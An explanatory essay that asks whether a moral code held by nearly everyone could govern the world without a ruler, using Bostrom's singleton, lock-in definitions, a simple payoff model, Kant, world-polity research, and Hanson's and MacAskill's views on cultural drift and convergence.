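# Could a moral code shared by everyone govern the world without a ruler?

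## What it means for a moral code to govern without a ruler

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the term in *What is a Singleton?* to study humanity's long-run future. He wrote that the agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

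Bostrom's concept of a singleton is much broader than government. A world government, whether a republic or a dictatorship, would qualify if it covered everyone within reach. (A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies nearby.) A sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would also qualify, but two of his examples have nobody in charge. Here, a ruler-free singleton means a moral code that nearly everyone holds and enforces, with no government, leader or machine in command. A moral code is a set of rules and values, religious or secular, about what people must, may and must not do. The question is whether such a code could arise, keep itself in force, and stay the same long enough to determine a civilization's future.

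### Two routes without a ruler

In one of Bostrom's examples without a ruler, which he calls convergent evolution, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. Nobody has to spread these values, because separate societies reach them independently.

In the other example, one self-enforcing code spreads until everyone has it. Bostrom suggests that the code might require its followers to treat each other better than outsiders, which would give outsiders a selfish reason to join once enough people have. Which code wins could then depend partly on which one happened to start spreading early. The mechanism, as he describes it, does not favour a good code over a bad one.

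It may seem odd to describe either outcome as a "decision-making agency", since a code doesn't decide anything. Bostrom's answer is that the common values, taken together with all the people and cultures that embrace them, form an agency in the broad sense he intends. An early mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998), in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, makes it easier to see what he was after. He was still looking for a really good definition, but he was clear that a singleton need not have a single mind and that the idea had more to do with global efficiency. As an example of what a singleton would rule out, he pointed to a paper by Robin Hanson in which rival colonists burn up the resources of space in a race to settle it. (Efficient for what? On that, Bostrom wrote, the hypothesis is silent.)

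By 2005 the one property that all singletons share had become the ability to solve global coordination problems, which are roughly the cases where everyone would be better off if all held back together but nobody can safely hold back alone. Arms races are the standard example. A world therefore counts as a singleton if it can stop an arms race or a land grab, whether or not anyone rules it. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "agency", but the question is the same without that word.

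### Why a shared code is not yet a singleton

Suppose that nearly everyone on Earth has come to share a code. In Bostrom's text that is still not enough, for two reasons.

One is monitoring, because his self-enforcing code spreads only if people can feasibly detect breaches and penalize them. If a code forbids secret weapons research but nobody can detect it, outsiders have no reason to comply, since they can profess the code and receive the better treatment that followers give one another while continuing the research.

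Bostrom doesn't repeat the monitoring requirement for convergent values, presumably because people who want the same things need less monitoring, but that is true only for some values. Two cultures that each prize their own survival above everything nominally hold the same value, yet they would still fight over the last well. Convergence produces a singleton only if the shared values favour the same state of the world, whoever holds them.

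The code's content also matters. It must be, in Bostrom's words, "sufficiently prescriptive to result in effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior" across world society. If everyone sincerely condemned murder and shunned murderers, but agreed on nothing else, two expeditions that landed on the same coast could keep the code perfectly and still quarrel over the land. They might rush to fence off the best ground, and arm themselves in case the others did. If everyone also agreed that the first party to arrive may claim a fixed area, and that nobody will trade with a party that takes more, both expeditions would know who has to move on, and so would everyone they might later want to trade with. This rule would allocate territory without a land office, and allocating territory is one of the things Bostrom expects a singleton to control.

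A person can also obey a ban on murder whatever the neighbours do, but the land rule is useless unless other people have the same rule and apply it the same way.

A code need not cover everything. In Bostrom's account, a singleton need not be monolithic and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. His 1998 post gives, as one possible global goal, that humans and posthumans should pursue their own ends free of coercion. A fairly thin code might be enough, provided it settles the matters in which one group can ruin things for the rest, such as weapons and territory. Bostrom uses some form of the word "sufficient" to qualify the number of adopters, the feasibility of monitoring and the prescriptiveness of the code, but he gives no figure for any of them.

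### Lock-in

A singleton need not last. A democratic world republic, for example, could change its aims at every election. Bostrom claims only that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable because of surveillance, mind control and other security technologies. Somebody usually operates these tools, so it isn't obvious how much of his claim applies to a world with nobody in command.

The word for the stronger idea is lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which is mostly about institutions run by AI, says that a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at some moment if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilizations.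 The paper's examples include human extinction and independent waves of colonization that leave in different directions, so that global coordination never again becomes feasible. The second would rule out a singleton.

Under this definition, Bostrom's convergence could produce a singleton without a lock-in event. If every advanced culture were bound to reach the same values, the well-informed observer would have known the outcome all along, so the arrival of the shared code would have locked in nothing. The spread of one code among several possible winners could count as lock-in, because the outcome was open beforehand.

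Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman chose this wording over a more familiar one from the philosopher Toby Ord, who described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. They object that this definition depends on who has which options, which is often hard to specify. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds that defining lock-in by impossibility leaves out some of the central cases, where the people in power could change their views and remake society but won't. A ruler-free code is surely one of those cases. Its followers could abandon it tomorrow if they all wanted to. It would stay in place because hardly any of them want to, and because of what the others would do to anyone who did.

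Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that this definition treats a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess the same as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Lock-in is therefore not a term of praise, and neither is "singleton". *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions by Formation Research, a group that works on lock-in, describes Ord's idea of a "desired dystopia", in which people want the world they have but are misguided, and the world falls far short of what they could have achieved. A ruler-free code that had gone wrong would probably look like this, with no tyrant to depose and little demand for change.

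The kind of lock-in relevant to moral codes is what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call global value lock-in. Before this event, powerful actors might adopt many different values. Afterward, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They also find the term useful for episodes that eventually end, as long as these last at least millions of years, far longer than recorded history, and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is.

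The definition covers only powerful actors. Suppose 99.99 per cent of eight billion people hold a code, leaving 800,000 who don't. If those 800,000 are scattered across every country, with ordinary jobs and no army, the code may be as secure as if they didn't exist. If they include the leadership of one well-armed state, there is no global value lock-in. The values of the powerful could also be locked in while billions of powerless people believed something else, but that would be rule by the powerful, and so not a ruler-free singleton.

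Lock-in also allows for some change. Forethought points out that a society might become locked into a narrow range of changing trajectories, such as cycles of boom and bust, and that there is no sharp line between lock-in and a large, predictable influence on the future. A code might also include a procedure for its own revision, in which case only the procedure has to stay fixed.

### Holding a code and complying with it

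So far, "sharing" a code has meant two different things. A person may follow a rule because they think it is right or because somebody is watching. Bostrom's two routes differ on this point. Cultures that converge on the same values hold those values, whereas an outsider who joins a spreading code out of self-interest has, at first, only decided that joining is to their advantage.

In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman (2006) sets out a distinction he first drew in the 1950s. In compliance, a person goes along with others to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In internalization, a person accepts a way of acting because it fits their own values. Kelman places identification between the two. In identification, a person goes along to keep up a relationship that is part of who they are, such as membership of a group they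 admire.

Compliant behaviour appears only when the person is observed, directly or indirectly. Behaviour based on identification needs no observer, but it appears only when the person has the relationship in mind. Internalized behaviour tends to appear whenever the relevant values are at stake, although competing values and the pressure of a situation can still override it. Kelman's first experimental test of the model used these conditions to tell the three apart. His subjects filled in one questionnaire while watched by the person who had tried to persuade them, one with that person only in mind, and one when that person was neither watching nor in mind.

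Each kind of conformity also ends for a different reason. According to Kelman, someone who complies with a rule stops when the social rewards seem to have changed, while someone who has internalized it stops when they come to believe it no longer serves their values. A code that rests on compliance is therefore vulnerable to any change in what other people will reward or punish.

*Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (Deutchman and Yang, 2026) similarly describes internalized norms as ones that people value as ends in themselves, so that breaking them brings guilt or shame, and treats internalization as a matter of degree. The paper also cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between social norms, which people follow to the extent that they believe others follow them and expect them to do the same, and moral norms, which people follow regardless.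 A code made of social norms could therefore collapse if people came to believe, even wrongly, that everyone else had stopped following it.

This causes some trouble for the land rule. Another theory that Deutchman and Yang discuss, social domain theory, separates moral norms, especially those against harm, from conventions such as dress codes, which people see as changeable and rather arbitrary. A ban on murder is plainly a moral norm. A rule that gives new land to the first comer rather than the winner of a lottery looks much more like a convention, though people may feel strongly about its fairness. So the rules that would turn a shared morality into a singleton may be the ones that people find harder to hold as their own.

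### Four conditions

Put together, these definitions give four conditions for judging any actual or imagined code.

1. Reach: nearly everyone holds the code, and the exceptions include nobody powerful enough to ignore or overturn it.
2. Enforcement: people can detect breaches, and they punish them without a ruler to organize the punishing.
3. Agreement: people read the code alike, including in cases that its earlier followers never met.
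4. Persistence: the content of the code stays the same from one generation to the next.

Reach, enforcement and agreement come more or less directly from Bostrom's note, and persistence comes from the idea of lock-in. A code that met every condition except persistence would be a singleton for a while but would not determine what happens in the long run. A code with reach and persistence but without enforcement or agreement would be a familiar kind of morality, old and widely loved, that people disagree about and often break.

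The conditions are not independent, because internalization affects both enforcement and persistence. It seems to help with enforcement. *How we learn social norms* presents a three-stage model of norm learning in which people who have internalized a norm also react emotionally when they see someone else violate it. Internalization should help with persistence too, since *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* describes internalized norms as extremely difficult to change and as making people's behaviour less flexible. Kelman, however, holds that internalized behaviour tends to be more flexible and more idiosyncratic, because it mixes with everything else a person values.

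The two descriptions are probably about different things, though they sound contradictory. One concerns whether a person will drop a norm when it stops benefiting them, and the other concerns how they apply the norm while they keep it. Someone can be nearly impossible to talk out of a code and still interpret it entirely in their own way. The two expeditions on the coast might both be devout, and each might be certain that the code entitles it to the land.

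## The case that a shared code could rule by itself

People don't have to be devout for a shared code to spread. In Bostrom's mechanism, outsiders can join purely to get the better treatment that members receive. A small model with made-up numbers helps show when this works.

### When joining pays

Suppose people meet in random pairs. A follower of the code loses *c* in every meeting by keeping it. Two followers each gain *b* from meeting, two non-followers each gain *a*, and neither person in a mixed pair gains anything.

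If a share *p* of the population follows the code, a follower can expect *bp* − *c* from a meeting, and a non-follower can expect *a*(1 − *p*). Joining pays when *bp* − *c* is larger than *a*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b*).

With *b* = 5, *a* = 2 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. When 30 per cent of people follow the code, a follower gets 0.5 per meeting and a non-follower gets 1.4, so followers quit. At 50 per cent, a follower gets 1.5 and a non-follower gets 1, so non-followers join, and each one who joins makes joining more attractive to the rest. Eventually everyone follows the code and gets 4 per meeting, twice what they got before it existed.

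Every code starts with a handful of followers, but even a group too small to meet the threshold can do better than its neighbours if its members reserve enough of their meetings for one another. The reserved fraction, *r*, must exceed (*a* + *c*)/*b*, which is 3/5 here. A sect whose members mostly trade with and employ each other could therefore grow from almost nothing, provided it stayed open to newcomers.

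By the same arithmetic, if people meet at random, everyone at the threshold gets about 1.14, less than the 2 they all started with. At that point the code has spread only partway and has divided society into two groups that can't deal with each other, and people join partly because life outside the code has got worse.

A shared code could last even if it made everyone worse off. If keeping it takes away 4 per meeting instead of 1, universal adoption leaves everyone with 1 per meeting, half of what they had before. Yet nobody gains by leaving alone, because a lone leaver has no one to deal with. This code would collapse if slightly more than a seventh of the population gave it up together, whereas the less demanding one would survive until more than four sevenths had.

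### When faking pays

Outsiders might also falsely claim to have joined. Suppose everyone now claims to follow the code, and in each meeting the other person detects a faker with probability *q* and refuses to deal. An honest follower gets *b* − *c*, while a faker avoids *c* and gets (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Honesty yields more only if *q* exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 1/5 with the original numbers.

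That isn't very demanding, and reputation makes it easier. If word gets round, so that an exposed faker also loses out on the next nine meetings, people need to catch only about one pretence in forty. The best argument for Bostrom's mechanism is probably that gossip might be enough for ordinary rules.

The sacrifice *c* varies. A government that gives up a decisive weapon may sacrifice far more than a shopkeeper who gives honest weight. If *c* is 4 for the government, then without reputation, others must catch more than four in five of its violations to deter it, and a secret laboratory is harder to spot than a false scale. The model also depends on people turning away a known cheat even when they could profit from dealing with him, an assumption that experiments on punishment can test.

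Guilt would lower the threshold. If *g* is the guilt a person feels from cheating, they are better off being honest once *q* exceeds (*c* − *g*)/*b*, and when *g* is larger than *c*, nobody needs to watch them. So the more deeply people internalize a code, the less policing it needs.

### Kant's ethical commonwealth

Immanuel Kant based a whole theory of moral union on this kind of inward allegiance. In Part Three of *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he observes that people corrupt each other just by living together. Their natural needs are few, but in company they worry that others will think them poor and despise them for it. This gives rise to envy, greed and the lust for power, even when the company isn't wicked. Kant concludes that individual effort can't make virtue secure, however good a person's intentions, and that human beings have a duty to unite under common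 laws of virtue. He calls this union an ethical commonwealth and holds that it should include all of humanity.

Kant argues that nobody may force people into a community governed by laws of virtue. Those laws concern people's reasons for acting, and coercion can change only their actions. He warns that a legislator who tried to compel virtue would defeat that purpose and make the state less secure.

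Kant doesn't expect this code to replace government, though so far it looks very much like a code without a ruler. He says people can create an ethical commonwealth only on the basis of an existing political one, whose citizens they remain. He also thinks it needs a lawgiver. A people can make its own public laws because those laws govern visible conduct, but no human judge can see inner morality. Kant concludes that the lawgiver must be God, who knows every heart and can give each person what their actions deserve.

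In terms of the model, Kant replaces the human police with an observer for whom *q* = 1. He doesn't want people to obey out of fear of this observer, since that would be compliance, not virtue. But it is far from clear that his commonwealth would hold together among people who had stopped believing in such an observer.

Kant also admits that the ideal is never wholly attainable, and that people can achieve only a lesser version of it, a church. The true church would have no sects, no hierarchy and only moral motives, and its constitution would never change, although its administrative rules could. These requirements are close to reach, agreement and persistence. Kant thinks only a purely rational faith could found such a church, because a faith based on historical events can convince only people who hear of the events and find the reports credible. But people struggle to believe that God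 wants nothing from them beyond a good life. They look for some special service to perform, so actual churches begin with a revelation and a scripture, which by Kant's reasoning can't bind everyone.

### A world culture without a world state

The sociologists Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) argued in *World Society and the Nation-State* that something like a secular shared code without a ruler already exists. In their account, countries copy a worldwide model of what a proper country is, including its goals, its institutions and the rights of its citizens. International organizations, professionals and activists spread the model. No world state imposes it, and they thought the process depends heavily on there being none.

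"World Society and the Nation-State" presents a thought experiment in which explorers discover an unknown society on an unknown island. Even knowing nothing about its traditions, one could predict that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations, economic statistics, schools, and citizens with familiar rights. Hardly anyone would propose to colonize it or debate whether the islanders had souls, as Europeans once did.

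Their evidence is that countries have become alike in ways that local conditions don't explain. The number of women at university grew fast everywhere, and at about the same time. If economic development had driven that growth, it should have happened mostly in rich countries, and if local culture had, mostly in Western and not in Islamic ones. Constitutions also came to promise both economic progress and individual rights, and mass schooling came to follow a fairly standard curriculum. In the 1950s UNESCO's statisticians chose to report enrolment in blocks of six, three and three years so that countries could be compared. Many countries then organized their schools that way, generally without asking whether it suited them.

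The model also has a form of enforcement. When a government resists, domestic groups supported by activists abroad can hold it to the goals it has already professed. Governments also have a financial incentive to conform. *The World Polity and Political Culture* notes that countries can adopt these models without huge costs and may then quickly receive foreign aid, loans and credit. This is Bostrom's mechanism with a low *c*. Even opponents conform in part. Meyer and colleagues observe that religious fundamentalists who reject much of modernity still call for nation building, mass schooling and modern health care.

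The obvious objection is that states adopt the code formally without following it. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this gap themselves and call it "decoupling". The islanders in their example would find it much easier to set up a ministry for the protection of women than to protect women.

Human rights treaties are a good test, because joining one is public and repression can be measured, if imperfectly. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, compared treaty ratification with government repression from 1976 to 1999. By 2001, 191 states had joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child and 124 had joined the Convention against Torture. But as the average state ratified more treaties, the share of states reported to be repressive also rose, although the rise later tapered off and better reporting might account for some of it. Guatemala had ratified all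 six core treaties by 1992, but its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui conclude that governments often ratify as window dressing, and that ratification can even shield a repressive government by making further outside pressure harder to apply.

The founders of the theory haven't resisted this finding. Meyer co-wrote a later study, Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer's *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, which notes that states with very bad records ratify at rates similar to those of states with good ones, and explains ratification as an easy way for them to look legitimate. *Sovereignty Relinquished*, a study of which states joined the main human rights covenants between 1966 and 1999, found that a treaty's provisions for surveillance and enforcement mattered more to the decision than what the treaty demanded, as the faking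 model would lead one to expect. Raising *q* makes professions of faith more honest, but fewer governments will make them, so strengthening a code's enforcement may reduce its reach.

Still, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that activists use even empty treaty promises to press governments, and that this pressure improves what governments do. But their *Justice Lost!* (2007) points to evidence that rights law works best in stable or consolidating democracies and where civil society is strong, which leaves out many of the worst abusers.

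Even if every state complied perfectly, this world culture wouldn't be a singleton, because much of it consists of norms of sovereignty, under which each state is an independent actor responsible for its own territory and defence. Two countries can therefore have matching constitutions, school systems and defence ministries and still aim their missiles at each other.

### A world with no rivals left

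If one code did become universal, it might be easier to keep than to establish. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that values change partly because cultures compete, whether by conquest, by attracting more immigrants or by having more children. He concludes that there would be far less reason for a value system shared by the whole world to change, in a passage Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

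Bostrom had described much the same effect as a danger. When a state stagnates, its rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and better-run societies elsewhere give its reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

The argument seems right about competition, but competition is only one source of change. Hanson objects that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive any of their members and still change their values a great deal. Most of these have rivals, so we can't use them to judge how much values would change in a world without rivals. His other example is harder to dismiss. Individual people change their values over a lifetime, and when someone loses their faith at fifty, competition usually isn't the cause.

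Hanson nevertheless thinks that values could settle quickly if central organizations or "mobs" came to regulate competition. A global mob that punished deviation would be an ugly way to enforce shared values, but it would do so without a ruler.

The historical record also gives limited support to a ruler-free code. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting value lock-in resulted from conquest. They are evidence that dominant values can last when imposed by military force. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed before the culture became more rigid. Schliesser replies that historians also call that era the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helped so many schools survive.

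A shared code would also have to end competition before it could benefit from its absence. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines futures in which competition pushes the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks it did with the rise of agriculture. He names three things that could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. A code without a ruler would have to provide the coordination. If the code consists only of sincerely shared ideals, people may keep competing and regret the result.

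### Whether everyone would converge anyway

Bostrom's other route was for advanced cultures to converge on the same values independently. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine a demanding version of this idea, asking whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. In Forethought's short summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill calls such convergence "pretty unlikely" and says he was surprised by how many people expected it.

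Part of their case is that present agreement is shallower than it looks. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a vaccine. If each had the technology to pursue their ideal directly, the first might want undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and the second would regard that as a disaster.

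People also haven't reflected on morality for very long, and their views may move further apart as they reflect more. Two walkers who set out from the same spot will be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they took, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Recent trends in values may not lead to a shared moral code. The World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, has found that societies tend to move towards secular and self-expressive values as they industrialize and then become knowledge economies, and most non-democracies now at least pretend to be democratic. But an analysis published in *Nature Communications*, and reported in *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), suggests that values may have diverged globally over the past 40 years. Forethought's essay also offers several explanations of the liberal trend that give no reason to expect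 it to continue. The trend may be an accident of history, and a different outcome of the Second World War could have led to a different one. It may suit post-industrial economies and end with them. Or globalization may have made it a disadvantage to be different.

Pressure to conform is a problem for independent convergence, but Bostrom's self-enforcing code depends on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. So a rule that people first obeyed under pressure can become one that their descendants believe in, although in this case the pressure came from a government.

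Their most general argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, then the correct morality would probably strike most people as strange, even alien. They might learn it and have no motivation to act on it, or avoid learning it because they suspected what it would require of them. If there are no such facts, it is hard to see why people with different starting points should reach the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians, who agree that the aim is the greatest total happiness, would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their original views. Advice from superintelligent machines wouldn't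 necessarily help, since people may want advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now.

This is a strong case against convergence on ultimate values, but a weaker one against a ruler-free singleton, because the values shared in a singleton need not be accurate. If realism is true and everyone adopts the same comfortable but mistaken values, MacAskill and Moorhouse would count that as a failure, but the result could still be a singleton. The two utilitarians could also disagree forever about the best kind of happiness and still accept a rule about who may settle which galaxy.

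MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about such bargains than about convergence. In one example, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way and total utilitarians take the other galaxies within reach, so both get nearly everything they want. But because the two sides want different things, each has a reason to cheat. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad. Without a way to enforce the bargain, each side would have to detect the other's breaches across intergalactic distances.

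## The case that a code without a ruler will drift or break up

MacAskill expects a code without rivals to face little pressure to change. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects such a code to change a great deal, mostly for the worse, because he thinks competition between cultures removes their mistakes.

Hanson (2025), in *Our Big Oops*, treats culture as a form of natural selection. People copy each other's behaviour, groups come to differ, and groups with useful habits outlast groups with harmful ones. A culture is adaptive, in his sense, if it helps its members survive and leave descendants who carry it on. (An adaptive culture needn't be a nice one.)

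*Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* represents cultures as a cloud of points and the adaptive ways of life as a region. Points inside the region multiply, and points outside it die off. The region moves as technology and circumstances change, and the points also drift on their own. The cloud keeps up with the region if there are many points, if points that leave the region die off quickly, and if neither the region nor the points move too fast.

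By Hanson's account, the world of 1700 met these requirements. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people living near the edge of survival. Neighbours would soon absorb a culture that adopted a harmful marriage custom. Since then, nation-states have merged the peasants into a hundred or two national cultures, and elites everywhere have become so alike that he speaks of a single world monoculture. Cultures now rarely die, because people are rich and mostly at peace. The world economy doubles in under twenty years, when it once took about a thousand years, and people most admire the activists who change morals.

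Hanson agrees that innovation in technology and business is going well, since one firm can try something new without asking the rest, but he worries about the things everybody has to do alike. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (2026), he places values and morals among the hardest things to vary locally, because cultures punish moral deviants. This is a difficulty for Bostrom's self-enforcing code, because the punishment that keeps people to the code also stops anyone from trying a different rule and showing that it works better. If the code covers the whole world, there is also no outside society that could test a different rule.

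A code could also stay the same while the world changed. Hanson would count that as maladaptive too, although the code would meet the persistence condition for as long as it had followers.

### Wandering and reversion

Hanson uses "drift" both for random wandering and for a return to human nature.

Norms can wander randomly, changing for reasons unrelated to whether the change is adaptive. Some of this comes from imperfect copying. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson points out that people infer abstract values from particular examples, and reach somewhat different conclusions. These errors may cancel out if people learn from many separate examples, but much less so if they all learn from the same film or famous event. People would probably learn a worldwide code from works and events known worldwide, so their errors would be less likely to cancel out.

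He also counts deliberate reform as random, because he thinks activists, even if they know exactly what they want, are guided by things that have little to do with a society's long-run survival.

Suppose a norm moves one unit in a random direction every generation. The steps partly cancel, so after a hundred generations it will typically be about ten units from where it started. If selection removed a fifth of the accumulated error in each generation, the typical distance would level off at about 1.7 units. Hanson fears that this correction has weakened while the steps have grown.

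Reversion is a return to habits that come naturally, once the pressures that trained people out of them ease. Hanson suggests that selection turned foragers into farmers, and that rich, safe people are now returning to forager ways. He expects them to have more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, work, religion and self-control. *Staying Like Foragers* extends the comparison to world elites, who talk until they reach a consensus that authorities everywhere feel pressure to follow, much as a forager band settles a problem by gossip.

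Reversion moves in one direction and presumably stops at some point. It would wear away a demanding code, but a code close to what people are already inclined to do could survive. Since Hanson's list includes less war, reversion might support a rule against arms races. Random wandering can affect any code, although Hanson argues in *Cultural Scope* that drift is probably less severe when culture governs less of people's behaviour. A code that covers only weapons and territory has fewer ways to go wrong than one that also covers diet, dress and marriage.

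### Replacement by more fertile groups

Hanson thinks selection now acts on cultures mainly through birth rates. People in the world monoculture have few children, while some small religious groups that keep apart from it, such as the Amish and Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews, have many. He expects groups like these to replace the monoculture within a few centuries. As a precedent, he cites the Christians of the Roman Empire, whose numbers by his account doubled every twenty years for three centuries.

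Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in North America in June 2026 and that their number doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, they would pass eight billion around 2310, after a little over 14 doublings. They would be easy to overlook for much of that time, numbering about 13 million in 2126 and 430 million in 2226.

Small changes in the growth rate move that date a long way. The profile puts the Amish population at 318,390 in 2017. Growth since then implies a doubling time of about 22 years, which makes the date three decades later. The latest year's increase of about 10,245 people implies a doubling time of 28 years and a wait of four centuries, though one year's estimate is weak evidence. *How Do I Count Thee?* measured the growth of Amish settlements, households, church districts and ordained men, and found that most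 doubling times were within a few years of 20.

Amish population growth depends on families averaging five or more children, and on at least 85 per cent of those children joining the church. If every couple had exactly five children, growth would stop if three in five left, ignoring early deaths and people who never marry. Amish families also look for affordable farmland and some rural isolation when they start settlements, and both would be scarce on a planet with billions of Amish.

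Even if the Amish population grew to eight billion, it isn't clear that everyone would follow one code. Elizabethtown College counts only groups that use horse-and-buggy transport, so a congregation that takes up cars drops out of the figures. Some people founded new settlements to get away from a conflict over church or leadership. At the present average of about 128 people per congregation, eight billion Amish would form more than 60 million congregations, and all of them would have to keep interpreting the code the same way.

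Ivan raised another objection, using Israel as his example. Very religious families there have many children, and some of those children become less religious. He argued that this flow could sustain the less fertile majority indefinitely. Hanson replied that a large, rich civilization attracts such people only while it remains large and rich. But he doesn't expect the Amish or Haredim to keep their own codes once they become dominant. He thinks they would grow wealthy, trade widely, form another monoculture and drift too. He therefore predicts a cycle of rise and fall in which no code achieves lock-in.

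### Whether the change is really drift

Falling fertility is Hanson's clearest example of a culture going wrong, but it has a rival explanation. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) presents research with Patrick Norrick that attributes the decline to modern life, which makes it easier to have no children and more expensive to have a third. On that account, people could have the same values as their grandparents but fewer children because they face different costs.

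Hanson accepts that something like this is happening. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, he lists nine ways in which old habits may misfire in new conditions. Pensions, for example, replace children as security in old age. He claims that a healthy process of cultural evolution would correct the misfires sooner. To estimate how much sooner, he asked five language models, and their median answer was about 5.5 times. That figure is a guess, and the argument needs a measurement.

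A deeper objection is that culture can improve without any group dying. *Why Culture Isn't Darwinian* argues that Darwin had to explain how lineages change even though parents don't pass on traits they acquire during life. Culture doesn't pose this problem because people can copy each other's improvements. Once somebody had put a handle on a teapot, other potters could do the same, so handles could spread without the makers of handleless teapots dying out. If people can likewise see that a moral rule is harmful and drop it, a single culture can correct itself. Hanson answers that reformers outside science and business mostly lack the data to tell which changes are adaptive.

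Selection between groups may also be weaker than Hanson's argument requires. It works only if groups stay different and those differences affect which groups survive. Ivan pointed out that people copy across group boundaries, so two companies' finance departments may have more in common with each other than with their own engineering departments. Hanson replied that this depends on the behaviour. Much of his evidence that selection between groups matters more than selection within them is indirect: more of today's species descend from ancestors in fragmented habitats such as reefs and rivers, and industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones. Neither fact shows that customs determined which peasant villages survived, and an epidemic in 1700 would often have wiped out a village regardless of its people's views on marriage.

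*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post about Hanson's 2024 talk, asks why this is a problem for humanity, since selection is working as it should when a more adaptive culture replaces a less adaptive one. Hanson answered that people value things about their culture that would be lost.

These critics may be right about civilization, but their argument does little to show that a code could be permanent. A society that abolishes slavery because of good arguments has changed its code as much as one that forgets its old rules. Reasoning would stop changing a code only if people ran out of reasons to change it or if everyone's reasons led to the same conclusions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that kind of convergence.

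### Steering needs somebody to steer

By 2026 Hanson had come to think that people would do better to steer culture deliberately than to revive blind selection, which would mean bringing back poverty, war and disease or breaking the world into isolated groups. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, he names four earlier writers who also wanted to manage cultural evolution, at least partly through government. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had argued for it in 1971. Hanson complains that none of the four offers a concrete way to keep the people in charge from serving themselves and their allies while pretending to manage culture. His own proposals rely on markets and on governments that answer to those markets.

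If he is right, a code needs an institution powerful enough to correct it. Perhaps that institution could be so limited that nobody would call it a ruler, but it would have to overrule popular moral movements, which are the main source of the changes that worry him.

### A code with no judge

Thomas Hobbes thought that people need a sovereign even to apply a code that nobody wants to change. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that all laws need interpretation, including the laws of nature, the moral rules that reason can discover without any government. He thinks these rules are easy to understand for anyone who reasons without bias or passion, but hardly anyone does so when their own interests are involved, so he calls the law of nature "of all laws the most obscure". Books of moral philosophy can't settle how to interpret it, because they contradict one another and because an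 opinion doesn't become law just by being true. In his view, only a judge with the sovereign's authority can end a dispute.

The two expeditions on the coast share a code that gives land to whoever "arrives" first. One saw the land first and the other set foot on it first, so each can read the code in its own favor. If each crew goes home and teaches its own reading, there will be two codes with the same wording.

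The usual reply is that customary law has worked without a sovereign. Hobbes anticipates this and says that custom, however old, becomes law through the sovereign's silent consent. But stateless communities have kept customary law with no sovereign to consent to it. Hobbes himself supplies part of the answer in chapter 15, where he includes a duty to submit disputes to an arbitrator among the laws of nature. The two crews could ask a third captain to decide, and traders could enforce the decision by refusing to deal with a crew that ignored it. After enough such cases, later crews would know what "arrives" means.

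This works best among people who have the same neighbours and need their good opinion. Arbitrators on different coasts could easily settle on different meanings. Hanson describes much the same pattern in the peasant world, where people within each village agreed but villages varied greatly.

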